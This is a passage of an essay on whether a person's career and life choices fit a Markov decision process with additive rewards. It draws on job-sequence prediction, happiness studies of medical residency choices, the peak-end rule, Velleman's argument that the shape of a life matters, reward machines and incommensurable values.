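Both career models also assume that a short description of the present is enough to predict what comes next. Economists have often gone further and predicted a worker's next occupation from the latest one plus a few summary figures. Vafa, Palikot and colleagues (2022), in *CAREER*, tested how much predictive accuracy this loses. Their model is a transformer, the kind of neural network used in modern language models, applied to sequences of jobs instead of words. They first trained it on the résumés of about 24 million Americans, with 330 occupations, and then adjusted it to three much smaller surveys, including the one Wolpin and Keane had used.

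The measure is *perplexity*, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the job a person actually has next. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to a typical probability of one in ten. The table gives the results for people whom the models had not seen in training:

| Model | Youth survey 1979 | Youth survey 1997 | Family survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov regression | 15.03 | 20.81 | 18.97 |
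| All past jobs, combined in a simple way | 13.09 | 16.20 | 16.21 |
| CAREER without résumés | 12.00 | 15.22 | 14.79 |
| CAREER with résumés | 11.32 | 14.15 | 13.88 |

The Markov regression had some memory, since it used the last two jobs and hand-made summaries of earlier employment. CAREER still raised the typical probability given to the correct job in the 1979 survey from 6.7% to 8.8%. The longer history explains only part of this improvement, because CAREER is also a more flexible model and learned from far more data. The second row is a fairer test of history alone, and it shows a clear gain in all three surveys.

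The evidence is more mixed for longer forecasts, where a long job history seems to help only if the model can find complicated patterns in it. When Vafa and colleagues predicted jobs six years ahead in the 1997 survey, the Markov regression had a perplexity of 36.59. The simple model with all past jobs was hardly better at 36.29, while CAREER reached 30.19.

A career could still be modelled as an MDP, but these results show that the state must include more than the current job. CAREER in effect enlarges the state automatically. It condenses the whole job history into a list of numbers and predicts the next job from that list alone. Adding the list to a standard wage equation also improved wage predictions, so the past matters for the monetary part of the reward as well as for the next state. However, the numbers are harder to interpret than a state such as "12 years of schooling and two years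 of blue-collar work".

A worker's history might also help with prediction because it is evidence of what kind of worker they are, even if it has no effect on what they do next. Suppose half of all workers leave their job with probability 0.5 every year, and the other half with probability 0.1, whatever they did before. An observer who can't see which group someone belongs to will still find that 43% of those who left a job last year leave again this year, compared with 24% of those who stayed.

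A career can therefore be Markov for the worker, who knows her own abilities and tastes, but not for an economist who sees only her résumé. Vafa and colleagues say that their model doesn't include unobserved characteristics such as skill, and accounts for them only indirectly through the job history. Their comparison can't separate the two explanations. Young workers may also not know their own abilities and tastes, if they discover what suits them only by trying it. Their past jobs then belong in the state as evidence of those abilities and tastes.

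CAREER estimates which job people with a given history tend to take next, but advising someone with an MDP requires an estimate of what would happen if that particular person took a particular step. If few nurses become software engineers, a predictive model will give that move a low probability. The reason could be that nurses who try it usually fail, or that hardly any of them want to try. A nurse considering the move needs to know which reason applies, and she can't learn that from job histories alone.

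## Medical graduates choosing a residency

Economists who model careers express a dislike of an occupation in dollars and infer how strong it is from people's choices. If the goal is a satisfying life, the reward for a year could instead be how happy that year is. People can report how happy they are or expect to be, so researchers can check whether people choose the option they think will make them happiest.

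In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014) studied American medical students choosing a residency, the three to seven years of specialist training after medical school. Students consider the choice for months, visit the programmes, and then submit a ranking to a national matching system that gives them almost no reason to misreport their preferences. Pay hardly affects the choice, because it depends mainly on the specialty, which students typically choose years earlier.

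### What the students expected and what they chose

The researchers approached nearly all 122 accredited medical schools, and 23 agreed to take part. About 18% of the roughly 3,200 graduating students at those schools completed the survey, and the analysis covers 561 of these respondents. The students answered after the deadline for ranking residencies but before they knew where they would go, so they had much the same information as when they chose.

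Each student listed her top four programmes and rated life in each from 1 to 100. Three of the ratings measured well-being:

- happiness on a typical day of the residency
- satisfaction with life as a whole during the residency
- position on a ladder from the worst possible life for her to the best possible

Nine more ratings covered features such as prestige, location, stress and how much the programme would suit a partner. For their top three programmes, students also predicted their average happiness during the first ten years of their career, during the rest of their career and after retirement.

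The researchers then compared every pair of programmes on a student's list. The table shows how often the programme she ranked higher also had the higher rating.

| Measure | Preferred programme rated higher | Equal | Preferred programme rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness during residency | 52% | 27% | 21% |
| Life satisfaction during residency | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| Ladder | 65% | 18% | 17% |
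| Happiness in four periods of life, combined | 62% | 10% | 28% |
| Three well-being ratings, combined | 75% | 3% | 22% |
| All 15 ratings, combined | 82% | 0% | 18% |

Expected well-being predicts the choices much better than chance. But in about a fifth of the pairs, students preferred the programme where they expected to be less happy on a typical day. Wrong forecasts can't explain this, because the comparison uses the students' own forecasts.

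Careless ratings might explain some of these cases, but the students also weighted the features differently in their rankings than in their well-being ratings. In the next table, a weight of 1 is the average for the nine features.

| Feature | Actual ranking | Happiness | Life satisfaction | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life seems worthwhile | 2.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Career prospects | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
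| Prestige and status | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Suits a partner | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Location | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Social life | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Ten extra points of prestige made up for a loss of about 16 points of social life in the actual rankings, but only about 3 points on the ladder and none on the happiness scale. The median error in the weights was 63% for the ladder and 99% for happiness.

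Well-being can still predict most choices because one programme is often better in most respects, so almost any weighting ranks it first. The weights matter when a student has to give up one thing for another, which is when she is most likely to want advice.

The true gap may be larger than measured, because students who had just ranked a programme first may have rated their future happiness there more generously to match. The 18% who responded may also not be typical. Of those in the analysis, 17% said their submitted list wasn't their true order of preference, often because of family or location. Leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

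### Momentary feelings added over time

A student's choices may not be the right standard for judging a sum of happiness. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish *decision utility*, the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from *experienced utility*, how pleasant or unpleasant it is. They imagine a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he is indifferent between the toasters even though one hurts him.

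Their basic quantity is *instant utility*, the pleasantness of a single moment, with zero for a neutral feeling. They set three conditions for the total utility of an episode:

1. Adding a neutral period doesn't change the total.
2. Making any moment more pleasant never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before or after.

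Given a technical assumption about continuity, they prove that these conditions hold exactly when totals rank episodes in the same order as

U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is the instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and assigns 0 to a neutral feeling. The function v is needed because the step from 8 to 9 on a pleasure scale may be worth more than the step from 1 to 2. If instant utility is measured so that equal steps count equally, v is unnecessary and the total is the sum of instant utility over time.

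In an MDP, the reward for a step would then be its pleasantness multiplied by its length, and the discount factor would be 1. Kahneman and colleagues reject discounting because they evaluate an episode as a whole, not from a particular date. They add that discounting favours actions with immediate benefits and long-term harms, including many self-destructive habits. Without discounting, the order of good and bad periods does not affect the total. The zero point is no longer arbitrary, because an extra year raises the total only if it is better than neutral.

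The third condition is similar to memorylessness in the theorem of Bowling and colleagues. Kahneman and colleagues accept that it fails for events, since whether a strenuous walk or a book is better for the afternoon depends on whether someone spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. They say the condition applies to feelings, which already reflect the morning, because a walk is less pleasant after tennis. This is enough to score a day that has already happened. But to plan a day, an MDP has to predict the feelings, so the state must include the morning.

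*Back to Kahneman* (2024) questions how often the conditions hold. The measurement has to capture everything relevant about each moment, and each episode has to be independent of the others it is combined with. A residency seems unlikely to meet these conditions, because it can affect how a doctor experiences the next thirty years.

The survey of medical students included a rough test of whether people choose by such a sum. Benjamin and colleagues combined the four forecasts of happiness, using the weights that best predicted the actual rankings:

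| Period | Approximate length | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Residency | 5 years | 4.5 |
| First ten years of career | 10 years | 4.6 |
| Rest of career | 23 years | 2.1 |
| Retirement | 15 years | 1.2 |

The first ten years of the career last twice as long as the residency but have about the same weight, which implies discounting. The best fit is a discount factor of 0.91 a year, so happiness thirty years away counts about 6% as much as happiness now. Even with these weights, the sum predicted choices less well than the single ladder rating.

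The students gave only one average for each long period, and for each period after the residency they expected exactly the same happiness from both programmes in more than half of the pairs. A finer measure might predict their choices better, but the result still counts against the descriptive claim that students choose the programme with the most expected happiness over a lifetime. It doesn't refute Kahneman and colleagues, who offer experienced utility as a standard for cases where someone has already judged that experience is what matters, and don't claim that people maximise it. They also say that experience is not what matters for every human outcome.

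### What patients remember

Anyone who applies this standard to her own life has to rely partly on memory, which is a poor record of totals. In one study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, patients rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average but varied widely in length. Patients' later ratings of how bad the procedure had been had almost no correlation with its length (0.03), but a correlation of 0.67 with the average of their discomfort at the worst moment and in the final moments. Psychologists call this pattern the *peak-end rule*.

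In a randomised trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after half of the examinations. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what had come just before. Patients who had the extra minute rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant than the other patients did, although the extra minute could only add to their total discomfort.

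Choices can also follow memory. In another experiment, 32 people held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to 15°C. For 21 of them, pain clearly fell during the extra 30 seconds, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 14. If the pain at 60 seconds was also the worst, the peak-end average was 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one. But total pain, summed second by second, was roughly 190 points higher in the long trial. When asked which trial to repeat, 17 of the 21 chose the long one.

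People disagree about whether the sum or the memory should decide. Kahneman and colleagues report that people who compare descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side almost always choose the one with less pain, which supports using the sum. Choosing the long trial therefore looks like a mistake that people would correct if they saw both records.

One argument for giving weight to memory is that a milder memory can do some good. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) reports that patients in a trial published in 2003 were more likely to return for another colonoscopy if doctors had prolonged the first one so that it ended less painfully. Armitage still considers it unacceptably paternalistic to do this without telling patients, who would probably regard the extra pain as significant. A defender of the sum can also count the benefits of a milder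 memory, because better health and pleasant recollections are future experiences. Kahneman and colleagues, for example, treat a safari and the later evenings of slides and stories as one outcome.

A harder objection to adding up moments is that a person's judgement of her life as a whole may matter in its own right, even if it differs from the sum of her moments. The medical students' choices fit this view better, since life satisfaction and the ladder predicted them better than happiness did. But a judgement of a whole life assigns a utility to a history, and splitting that utility into yearly rewards may require the history-dependent rewards that make the hypothesis trivial.

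The peak-end rule may not extend to careers, because the classic experiments used short and mostly unpleasant episodes. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) cites evidence that the rule weakens about three to seven weeks after the event. It also cites a study in which people's memories of whole days followed the time-weighted average of their feelings and depended little on how the day ended. *Mental effort and discomfort* (2018) studied a demanding mental task and found that the average, the peak and the end all helped predict what people remembered, but the total did not.

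Judging residencies by their average year or by the total over all their years gives the same ranking when they are equally long, but can give different rankings when they aren't. Three bad years and six equally bad years have the same average, so someone who judges by averages will underestimate how bad a long, unpleasant residency is.

### Letting a coin decide

People can also be wrong about which option will make them happier. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) studied people who couldn't make up their minds. Visitors to his website chose a question, such as whether to quit a job, end a relationship or go back to school, and tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change, and tails meant keeping things as they were for at least two months. The site recorded about 22,500 usable tosses, and Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months later.

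For important decisions, getting heads made people 11 percentage points more likely to make the change. Because the toss was random, the heads and tails groups were alike on average beforehand. Levitt could therefore estimate the effect of a change by dividing the difference in average happiness between the groups by the difference in the share who made the change. He estimated that an important change raised happiness after six months by 2.15 points on a ten-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 3.4. Important changes had no clear effect after two months, and less important ones had no clear effect at either date.

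People who can be swayed by a coin toss presumably see the two options as about equally good. If they wanted only happiness and judged it correctly on average, following the coin would not affect their happiness. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes.

The residency study suggests another explanation, that people may know leaving a job would make them happier but hesitate because of their family or status. In Levitt's two-month survey, people who made an important change because of the coin were also much more likely to say they had decided correctly, which is some evidence against this explanation. But someone who has just resigned has a motive to believe the decision was correct.

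The size of the effect is uncertain. The average difference between the heads and tails groups was only about 0.24 points. The method attributes all of it to the one person in nine who acted differently because of the coin, which gives a gain of 2.15 points for those people. If heads also made everyone 0.1 points happier in another way, such as by encouraging them, this alone would add about 0.9 points to the estimate.

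Participants were mostly young, male and highly educated, and many were fans of Levitt's *Freakonomics* books and podcast. Many did not complete the later survey. Levitt's 2016 working paper of the same title reports that, among participants whose friends also answered, 86% of those who had followed the coin completed the two-month survey, compared with 80% of those who hadn't.

Results for single decisions are even less precise. The estimated gain from quitting a job was 5.2 points, with a confidence interval from about 0.7 to 9.7, but the largest possible change on the scale is nine points. For going back to school, the estimate was zero, with an interval from about −2.5 to 2.5. The study is good evidence that undecided people can misjudge what will make them happier, but it doesn't show how large the mistake usually is or whether a new job is still better after ten years.

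### Reward as whatever a person values

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that reward may stand for whatever a person values on reflection, including prestige or a partner's wishes, so happiness was the wrong thing to add up. Benjamin and colleagues similarly suggest treating well-being as one of several inputs into preferences, and they expect that an index of everything the students considered would closely match their choices. With this broader definition of reward, the representation reading still holds as long as the resulting preferences satisfy the axioms.

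But we can no longer use such a reward to show that a choice was mistaken. Kahneman and colleagues point out that economists who infer utility from choices assume, without testing it, that people maximise utility. On that assumption, the patient with amnesia would not be making a mistake by using the faulty toaster, and Levitt's participants could not have been too cautious.

The words "on reflection" partly solve this problem, because the patient would reject the faulty toaster if he knew about the shocks. But a student who knows the facts and still can't rank two programmes has no settled preference to measure, so no rewards can guide her until she decides.

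Assigning rewards can help a graduate who is sure about some comparisons and unsure about others. She may know how much prestige she would give up to live in the same city as her partner. From a few such comparisons, she can work out how much weight she gives each factor, then apply those weights to the harder choice if they still hold there. Weights from other students are a poor substitute because they average over people who may want different things.

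If the calculation ranks a programme in Boston first and a graduate is disappointed, she must decide whether to trust the weights or her disappointment. She could change the weights until her favourite comes first. The calculation may then have helped her discover what she wanted, but the final rewards only record her decision.

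## Two lives with the same total in a different order

Someone who adds up happiness without discounting gets the same total whether the good years come first or last. The philosopher David Velleman challenges this way of valuing a life in *Well-Being and Time* (1991). He compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, followed by setbacks in early adulthood, then success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then declines through disasters in midlife to misery in old age. Each moment in one life matches an equally good moment in the other, so the sums of momentary well-being are equal. Velleman expects most people to think the improving life is better.

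His argument requires only that it be reasonable to prefer a life that improves, even if that preference is mistaken. If the value of a life were the sum of the values of its moments, the two lives would be equally good, and nobody could reasonably think otherwise. But even people who don't share the preference for improvement can see that it is reasonable.

Velleman adds that if the value of a life were a sum, its first years would limit its final value. Suppose a life lasts 80 years and each year contributes between −1 and 1. After fifteen perfect years, the total can't fall below −50, and after fifteen terrible ones it can't rise above 50. Velleman objects that nobody who reads the opening chapters of a biography thinks the early years have set such limits. This argument is less convincing than the first, because a defender of the sum can accept the limits. It isn't absurd to say that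 fifteen happy years still count, however miserable the later ones are.

### What later events do to earlier ones

Velleman builds on an example by the philosopher Michael Slote. One politician gains power late, after years without it, and dies in office. Another has the same success when young, then loses power and never regains it. Slote thinks the first is more fortunate because what happens late in life matters more.

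Velleman agrees about the politicians but gives a different reason. He suspects that a politician who knew nothing else about his life wouldn't mind whether his ten successful years came in his thirties or his fifties. The politician would care if he learned that the late success would complete a slow rise, or that the early one would precede a sudden fall. On this view, later events change what earlier events mean, and an event's meaning determines what it contributes to the life.

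The upward trend isn't enough either. After years of struggle, a politician may be equally well off from then on whether he wins an election or wins the lottery and retires. But the election would reward his struggle, while the lottery win would make it superfluous. Similarly, ten unhappy years of marriage may end in divorce and a happy second marriage, or the couple may work through their troubles and become equally happy together. The person is equally well off at every moment in both lives, but can see the bad years as wasted in the first and as the foundation of later happiness in the second.

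Velleman prefers the ending in which the effort to save the first marriage pays off, even when both endings fulfil equally strong desires. In the original example, only the second life fulfils the wish to make that marriage work, which could explain the difference. He therefore supposes that the person also had an equally strong wish to start afresh with someone else, but never acted on it. Each ending then fulfils one old desire and frustrates the other.

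### Three defences of the sum

Defenders of the sum can reply that people don't imagine the totals as equal. They may assume that adults feel triumph and misery more intensely than children do, which would give the improving life a higher total. Velleman answers that people who prefer this life would give a different reason, that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse. But people's explanations are a poor guide to what influenced their judgement, and it is hard to imagine two eighty-year lives with exactly equal totals. In real life, a peaceful old age also brings pleasant memories of having overcome difficulties, and those memories count towards the sum.

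Another reply is that a worse beginning can also give a life an upward slope. Suppose a successful woman of eighty has lost all memory of her first forty years. If someone told her that those years had been miserable, she would hardly be glad that her life had improved so much. This suggests that shape matters less than the total, but it doesn't show that shape counts for nothing, because the miserable beginning also lowers the total.

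The last defence keeps the sum but allows later events to change the value of earlier moments. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, argues that an upward slope is appealing only as a sign that the events of a life are related in valuable ways. These relations affect how good each event is for the person at the time. An early sporting triumph is worth more if it leads to a great career than if disgrace follows. The values of the moments still add up, but nobody can know the value of a moment until the life is over.

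### The economists' sum

*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces the use of discounted sums in economics to an article Paul Samuelson published in 1937. Earlier economists had discussed many reasons why people care about the future or neglect it, including self-restraint, the wish to leave an inheritance, the uncertainty of life and the pull of immediate pleasure. Samuelson's *discounted utility* model replaced these with a single discount rate, ρ. In this model, the value of a life is its return in an MDP where the reward for each period is the utility of what the person consumes then and the discount factor is 1 ÷ (1 + ρ).

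Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum, and he denied that his notion of utility had any connection with welfare. Economists nevertheless adopted the model to predict behaviour and evaluate public policies. Frederick and colleagues attribute its success largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to the formula for compound interest. The model gained further authority in 1960, when the economist Tjalling Koopmans derived it from axioms. He wanted to show that under certain conditions people must prefer good things sooner, and didn't argue that people fit the model or should.

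The order of events matters in this model, but in the opposite direction from Velleman's intuition. If an eighty-year life has four equal stages, with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and then 4 a year, the undiscounted total is 200, the same as for the reverse order. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, the improving life is worth about 29 at birth and the declining one about 69.

Two assumptions exclude any other influence of order. The first, *consumption independence*, is that what a person consumes in one period doesn't affect her preferences about other periods. If this holds, whether she had Italian food last night makes no difference to her choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight. Samuelson and Koopmans both saw that this was unrealistic. Samuelson wrote in 1952 that the wine he drank yesterday could affect how he weighed wine against milk today. Koopmans admitted that there was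 no clear reason for goods to complement each other only within a single period.

The assumption is easy to confuse with the independence axiom for lotteries. Only one outcome of a lottery happens, so there is a good case for ignoring the others when valuing it. But all the periods of a life happen, and one period can change what another is like.

Velleman rejects *utility independence*, the assumption that once the well-being in each period is known, its pattern makes no difference beyond the effect of discounting. Under this assumption, a steady life is no better or worse than a life of extreme highs and lows with the same discounted total. Kahneman and colleagues could defend the sum against the restaurant example by saying that feelings already reflect earlier experiences, as with the walk after tennis. This defence doesn't work against Velleman, because his two lives contain equal amounts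 of well-being once all these effects are included.

### Rising salaries

Economists and psychologists have tested whether people prefer outcomes that improve over time when the total is the same. In *Do Workers Prefer Increasing Wage Profiles?* (1991), Loewenstein and Sicherman asked museum visitors to choose between ways of paying the same total salary for otherwise identical jobs. In one comparison, 83% preferred a salary that rose gradually from $23,000 to $27,000 over one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. Accounts differ on whether the job lasted five or six years.

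The discounted sum of the payments can't be higher for the rising salary at any discount factor between 0 and 1. Choosing the rising salary also costs an employee about $1,200, valued at the start of the job, if the job lasts six years, pay changes in equal steps and savings earn 5% a year. The employee could take the falling salary instead, save part of the early pay, spend as much each year as on the rising salary, and still have money left.

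A preference for rising pay isn't necessarily a preference for rising well-being. People may want rising pay because they doubt that they would save, or because they see a raise as a sign of success. Loewenstein and Sicherman considered several explanations, including that people associate wages in particular with productivity, and that they care about changes in consumption as well as its level. Duffy and Smith (2013) point out in *Preference for increasing wages* that the preference for a rising income was stronger when Loewenstein and Sicherman described the money as wages than when they described it as rent, although a general taste for improvement should apply to both.

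Duffy and Smith asked 105 economics students to choose among six salary profiles for a six-year job. All six paid the same total, but one was flat and the other five rose at different rates. To stop students from assuming that a steep rise would continue, Duffy and Smith told them that they would be promoted or fired after the sixth year whichever profile they chose. The profiles were numbered from 1 (flat) to 6 (steepest), and the average choice was 3.1 for a base salary of $17,000 and 3.9 for one of $97,000.

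These averages are less striking than they look, because five of the six options rose and a student who picked at random would average 3.5. The clearer result is that steeper profiles were more popular at higher salaries. Students who chose steeper salaries were no more likely to want their working hours to fall over time, which again suggests that the preference isn't a general taste for improvement. The salaries were hypothetical, and other research shows that preferences for improving sequences depend on how researchers ask about them.

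People's preferences also depend heavily on whether they see events separately or as a sequence. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, report that the value people give to a sequence isn't the sum of the values they give to its parts. Someone may want a single good thing as soon as possible, as the discounted sum predicts, but prefer to save the best for last when she sees several events as a sequence. Her choices between individual jobs might therefore imply different rewards from her choices between whole careers.

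Frederick and colleagues observe that people who depart from the discounted sum often don't regard their choices as mistakes. This weakens the reply that violations of the axioms are mistakes people would correct on reflection. For salaries, though, the fact that an employee can save is a strong argument for the discounted sum, and many people haven't heard it.

### Five more pleasant years

Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi (2001) asked people to judge whole lives from short descriptions. LitCharts' study guide to Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* outlines one of their cases. Jen never married and had no children. She was extremely happy all her life, then died instantly and painlessly in a car crash, at 30 in one version and at 60 in another. Other versions added five years that were pleasant, but less so than before. Different participants read different versions, and the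 researchers asked them how much total happiness Jen had experienced.

Doubling the length of Jen's life did not change the ratings, and adding five pleasant years lowered them. Suppose an extremely happy year counts as 9 and a pleasant one as 6. A life of 30 extremely happy years then totals 270. Adding five pleasant years raises the total to 300 but lowers the average from 9 to about 8.6. Doubling the 30 years raises the total to 540 and leaves the average at 9. Participants seem to have judged the average or the ending, much as patients did when they remembered a medical procedure, although they were asked about the total.

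The result gives defenders of the sum some support. If people ignore length when they judge a life, their preference for an improving life may likewise come from giving too much weight to the ending. Ignoring length seems to be a mistake, since most people would presumably accept five extra pleasant years for themselves. But Velleman's two lives are equally long, so neglect of length can't explain the preference between them, and that preference doesn't obviously disappear when people think about it carefully.

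### Two stages and four lives

A smaller example shows exactly where a sum fails. Suppose a life has two stages, each of which can be low (L) or high (H), and a person assigns these utilities:

| Life | Utility |
|---|---|
| LL | 0 |
| HL | 3 |
| LH | 6 |
| HH | 7 |

As in the city and country example, additive rewards would make LH and HL together worth as much as LL and HH together. Here LH and HL add up to 9 and LL and HH add up to 7, so no additive rewards can produce these values.

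The sum fails because a high second stage adds 6 after a low one but only 4 after a high one, not because LH is preferred to HL. If HH were worth 9, a high stage could earn 3 when it comes first and 6 when it comes second, and all four utilities would be sums. Slote's view that late success counts for more therefore fits an ordinary MDP, as long as the state includes the person's age.

An additive model fits this example better than the city-and-country one, where the best fit gave all four plans the same value. Here the best fit assigns 0.5 to LL, 2.5 to HL, 5.5 to LH and 7.5 to HH. Each value is wrong by 0.5, but the order is right, so the model is good enough for choosing between lives whose outcomes are certain.

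The additive model can still give bad advice under uncertainty. Suppose years of hard training (a low first stage) lead to a high second stage with probability 0.95, while an easier start (a high first stage) does so with probability 0.6. By the person's own utilities, the hard start is worth 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 and the easy one 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.4. With the fitted values, the hard start is worth 5.25 and the easy one 5.5, so the model wrongly recommends the easy start.

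### Putting the first stage into the state

State augmentation solves the problem. If the state in the second stage records what the first was like, these rewards reproduce all four utilities without discounting:

| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| Low, at any time | 0 |
| High, first | 3 |
| High, after low | 6 |
| High, after high | 4 |

LH is now worth 0 + 6 and HH is worth 3 + 4, and the rewards are Markov rewards again.

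Step-dependent discount factors, which Bowling and colleagues allow, would also work in this case. A high second stage could have a value of 6, with a discount factor of 1 after a low first stage and two thirds after a high one. But unlike state augmentation, this would apply the same factor to everything later in life, so a person who had a happy youth would also have to count suffering in old age as a third less important.

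However, the rewards now measure what each stage contributes to the value of the life, not how well off the person is at the time. Velleman could stipulate that a high second stage feels just as good after a high first stage as after a low one, yet the table gives it 4 in one case and 6 in the other. If the person's utilities are reasonable, Velleman is right that a good life isn't a sum of momentary well-being. The reward hypothesis still holds because a reward can stand for anything a person values. Velleman also rejects the idea that someone's well-being at a moment is just that moment's share of the value of the whole life, but the repair doesn't require it.

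The unhappy marriage fits the same pattern. Suppose ten years of strife are worth −10, later happiness is worth 20 in either marriage, and the life gains a further 6 if the bad years turn out to be the foundation of the good ones. For Velleman, the 6 comes from the story that connects the bad years with the good. Dorsey might say instead that the bad years are worth −4. An MDP without discounting can add 6 when the marriage recovers, which gives a total of 16 on both accounts. With discounting, the two accounts could give different totals, because the result would depend on whether the 6 belonged to the earlier years or the later ones.

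The extra reward also affects the decision to stay. Suppose that after the ten bad years the person can leave for a second marriage that is sure to be happy. Leaving is worth 20, and staying is worth 26 if the first marriage recovers and 0 if it doesn't. Staying is better if the probability of recovery is above 20 ÷ 26, or about 77%. Without the extra 6, staying would be worth at most 20, so it could never be better than leaving.

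This looks like the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people persist with something because of what they have already put into it. The calculation counts only future rewards, but one of those rewards exists only because of the past strife. The optimal policy is the same whether the 6 reflects something valuable about the life or a reluctance to admit failure, so the person has to decide which it is before she enters the number.

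### Machines that remember just enough

Robotics researchers also need rewards that depend on order and have developed ways to keep the memory small. One is the *reward machine*, which consists of a few memory states, rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) say it supplies just enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward back into a Markov one.

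In their example, an agent on a grid has to find equipment, then gold or platinum, and then take the ore to a market. It earns 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, but nothing if it goes to the market without doing the earlier steps in order, or if it falls into a trap. Five memory states are enough, without storing the route: nothing found, equipment found, gold found, platinum found and finished. Corazza and colleagues extend the method to rewards that vary at random, such as market prices, and show that two machines with the same expected rewards lead to the same best policy.

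An agent with a reward machine plans in an MDP whose state combines the situation in the world with the machine's memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) uses the example of a robot that has to visit two offices in the right order and return to its starting point. The map has 15 × 11 = 165 positions. With four memory states, one for each level of progress, the enlarged MDP has at most 660 states. If the robot can move in four directions, there are about a trillion possible sequences of twenty moves.

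Most reward machines need a programmer to write rules for recognising the relevant events, such as reaching an office. Krug and Neider replace these rules with conditions on the state itself, such as a range of coordinates. Their method can also learn the machine, starting with one memory state and building a new machine whenever the robot's rewards contradict the current one.

A robot can learn this way because it makes many attempts and the environment supplies the rewards. A person planning her life has neither advantage, so she has to say for herself which events matter and what would make up for a bad start.

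Ordinary reward machines also can't count without limit, because they have a fixed number of memory states. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, replace them with small programs that can store variables. Such a program can require a robot to come back south exactly as far as it went north, however far that was. But the number of possible memory states may then become infinite. The limit on counting matters less for a career. Someone who wants at least as many good years as bad ones in a forty-year career only needs to count good years up to forty.

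The size of the state depends on how much of the past she needs to keep. The table shows the possibilities for a person who chooses among five options every year for forty years.

| What the state records after forty years | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| Whether she struggled early on | 2 |
| How many years she spent on each option | 135,751 |
| The number of years on each option and the latest option | fewer than 680,000 |
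| The full sequence of choices | about 9 × 10²⁷ |

The state in Wolpin and Keane's career model leaves out most of the order in which events happened. The model can't distinguish a nurse who struggled first and flourished later from one who did the reverse, unless the modeller adds a variable for that difference. If the modeller cares about only a few such patterns, a few extra memory states are enough.

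Velleman's view of meaning may require the state to include much more. Any misfortune that a later success could still redeem has to stay in the state. The model can drop a misfortune once its meaning is settled, because the reward for it has already been added. But if a new event can always change the meaning of any part of the past, the state has to contain the full history, and only the trivial version of the reward hypothesis is left.

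## Law or music: several goods, minimum standards and risk

Expanding the state to record everything that has happened to a person doesn't determine which of two lives is better for her. In Joseph Raz's standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts, someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other, but they don't seem equally good either. If she really neither prefers one career nor is indifferent between them, her preferences violate completeness, and no single reward can represent them, even one that depends on her whole history.

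### The small-improvement argument

It's tempting to say that a person who prefers neither career must be indifferent between them, which completeness allows. Raz and others have an argument against this, and Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, develops it with a choice between corporate law and philosophy. Applied to law and music, it has three premises:

1. She prefers neither law to music nor music to law.
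2. She prefers law with an extra $1,000 to the same legal career without it.
3. She doesn't prefer law with the extra $1,000 to music.

If she were indifferent between law and music, then by transitivity she would prefer law with the extra $1,000 to music, because she prefers it to law alone. She doesn't prefer it to music, so she isn't indifferent. Utilities can't reproduce this pattern, because if law and music had the same number, even the smallest improvement to law would put it ahead. Someone could defend completeness by giving up transitivity, but rewards require both.

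Chang also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to a particular pair of careers. Suppose that a high enough salary would make law better than music and a low enough one would make it worse, but that a single dollar can never turn law from the worse career into the better one. Then at some salary in between, law must be neither better nor worse than music. The two careers can't be equally good at that salary. If they were, fifty cents more would make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar could turn law from the worse career into the better one, which contradicts the assumption.

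### Ignorance, vagueness or parity

Chang uses a choice between coffee and tea to answer the objection that one career is better, or they are exactly equal, and the person just doesn't know which. Someone who has tasted both drinks may judge that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. The taster is the authority on what tastes better to her, so it is hard to see what she could be ignorant of.

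People can be ignorant of much more about a career than about a drink. But even if there is a hidden fact about which career is better, a person who can't rank them has no preference from which to derive a reward, just like the medical student who knows the facts and still can't rank two programmes.

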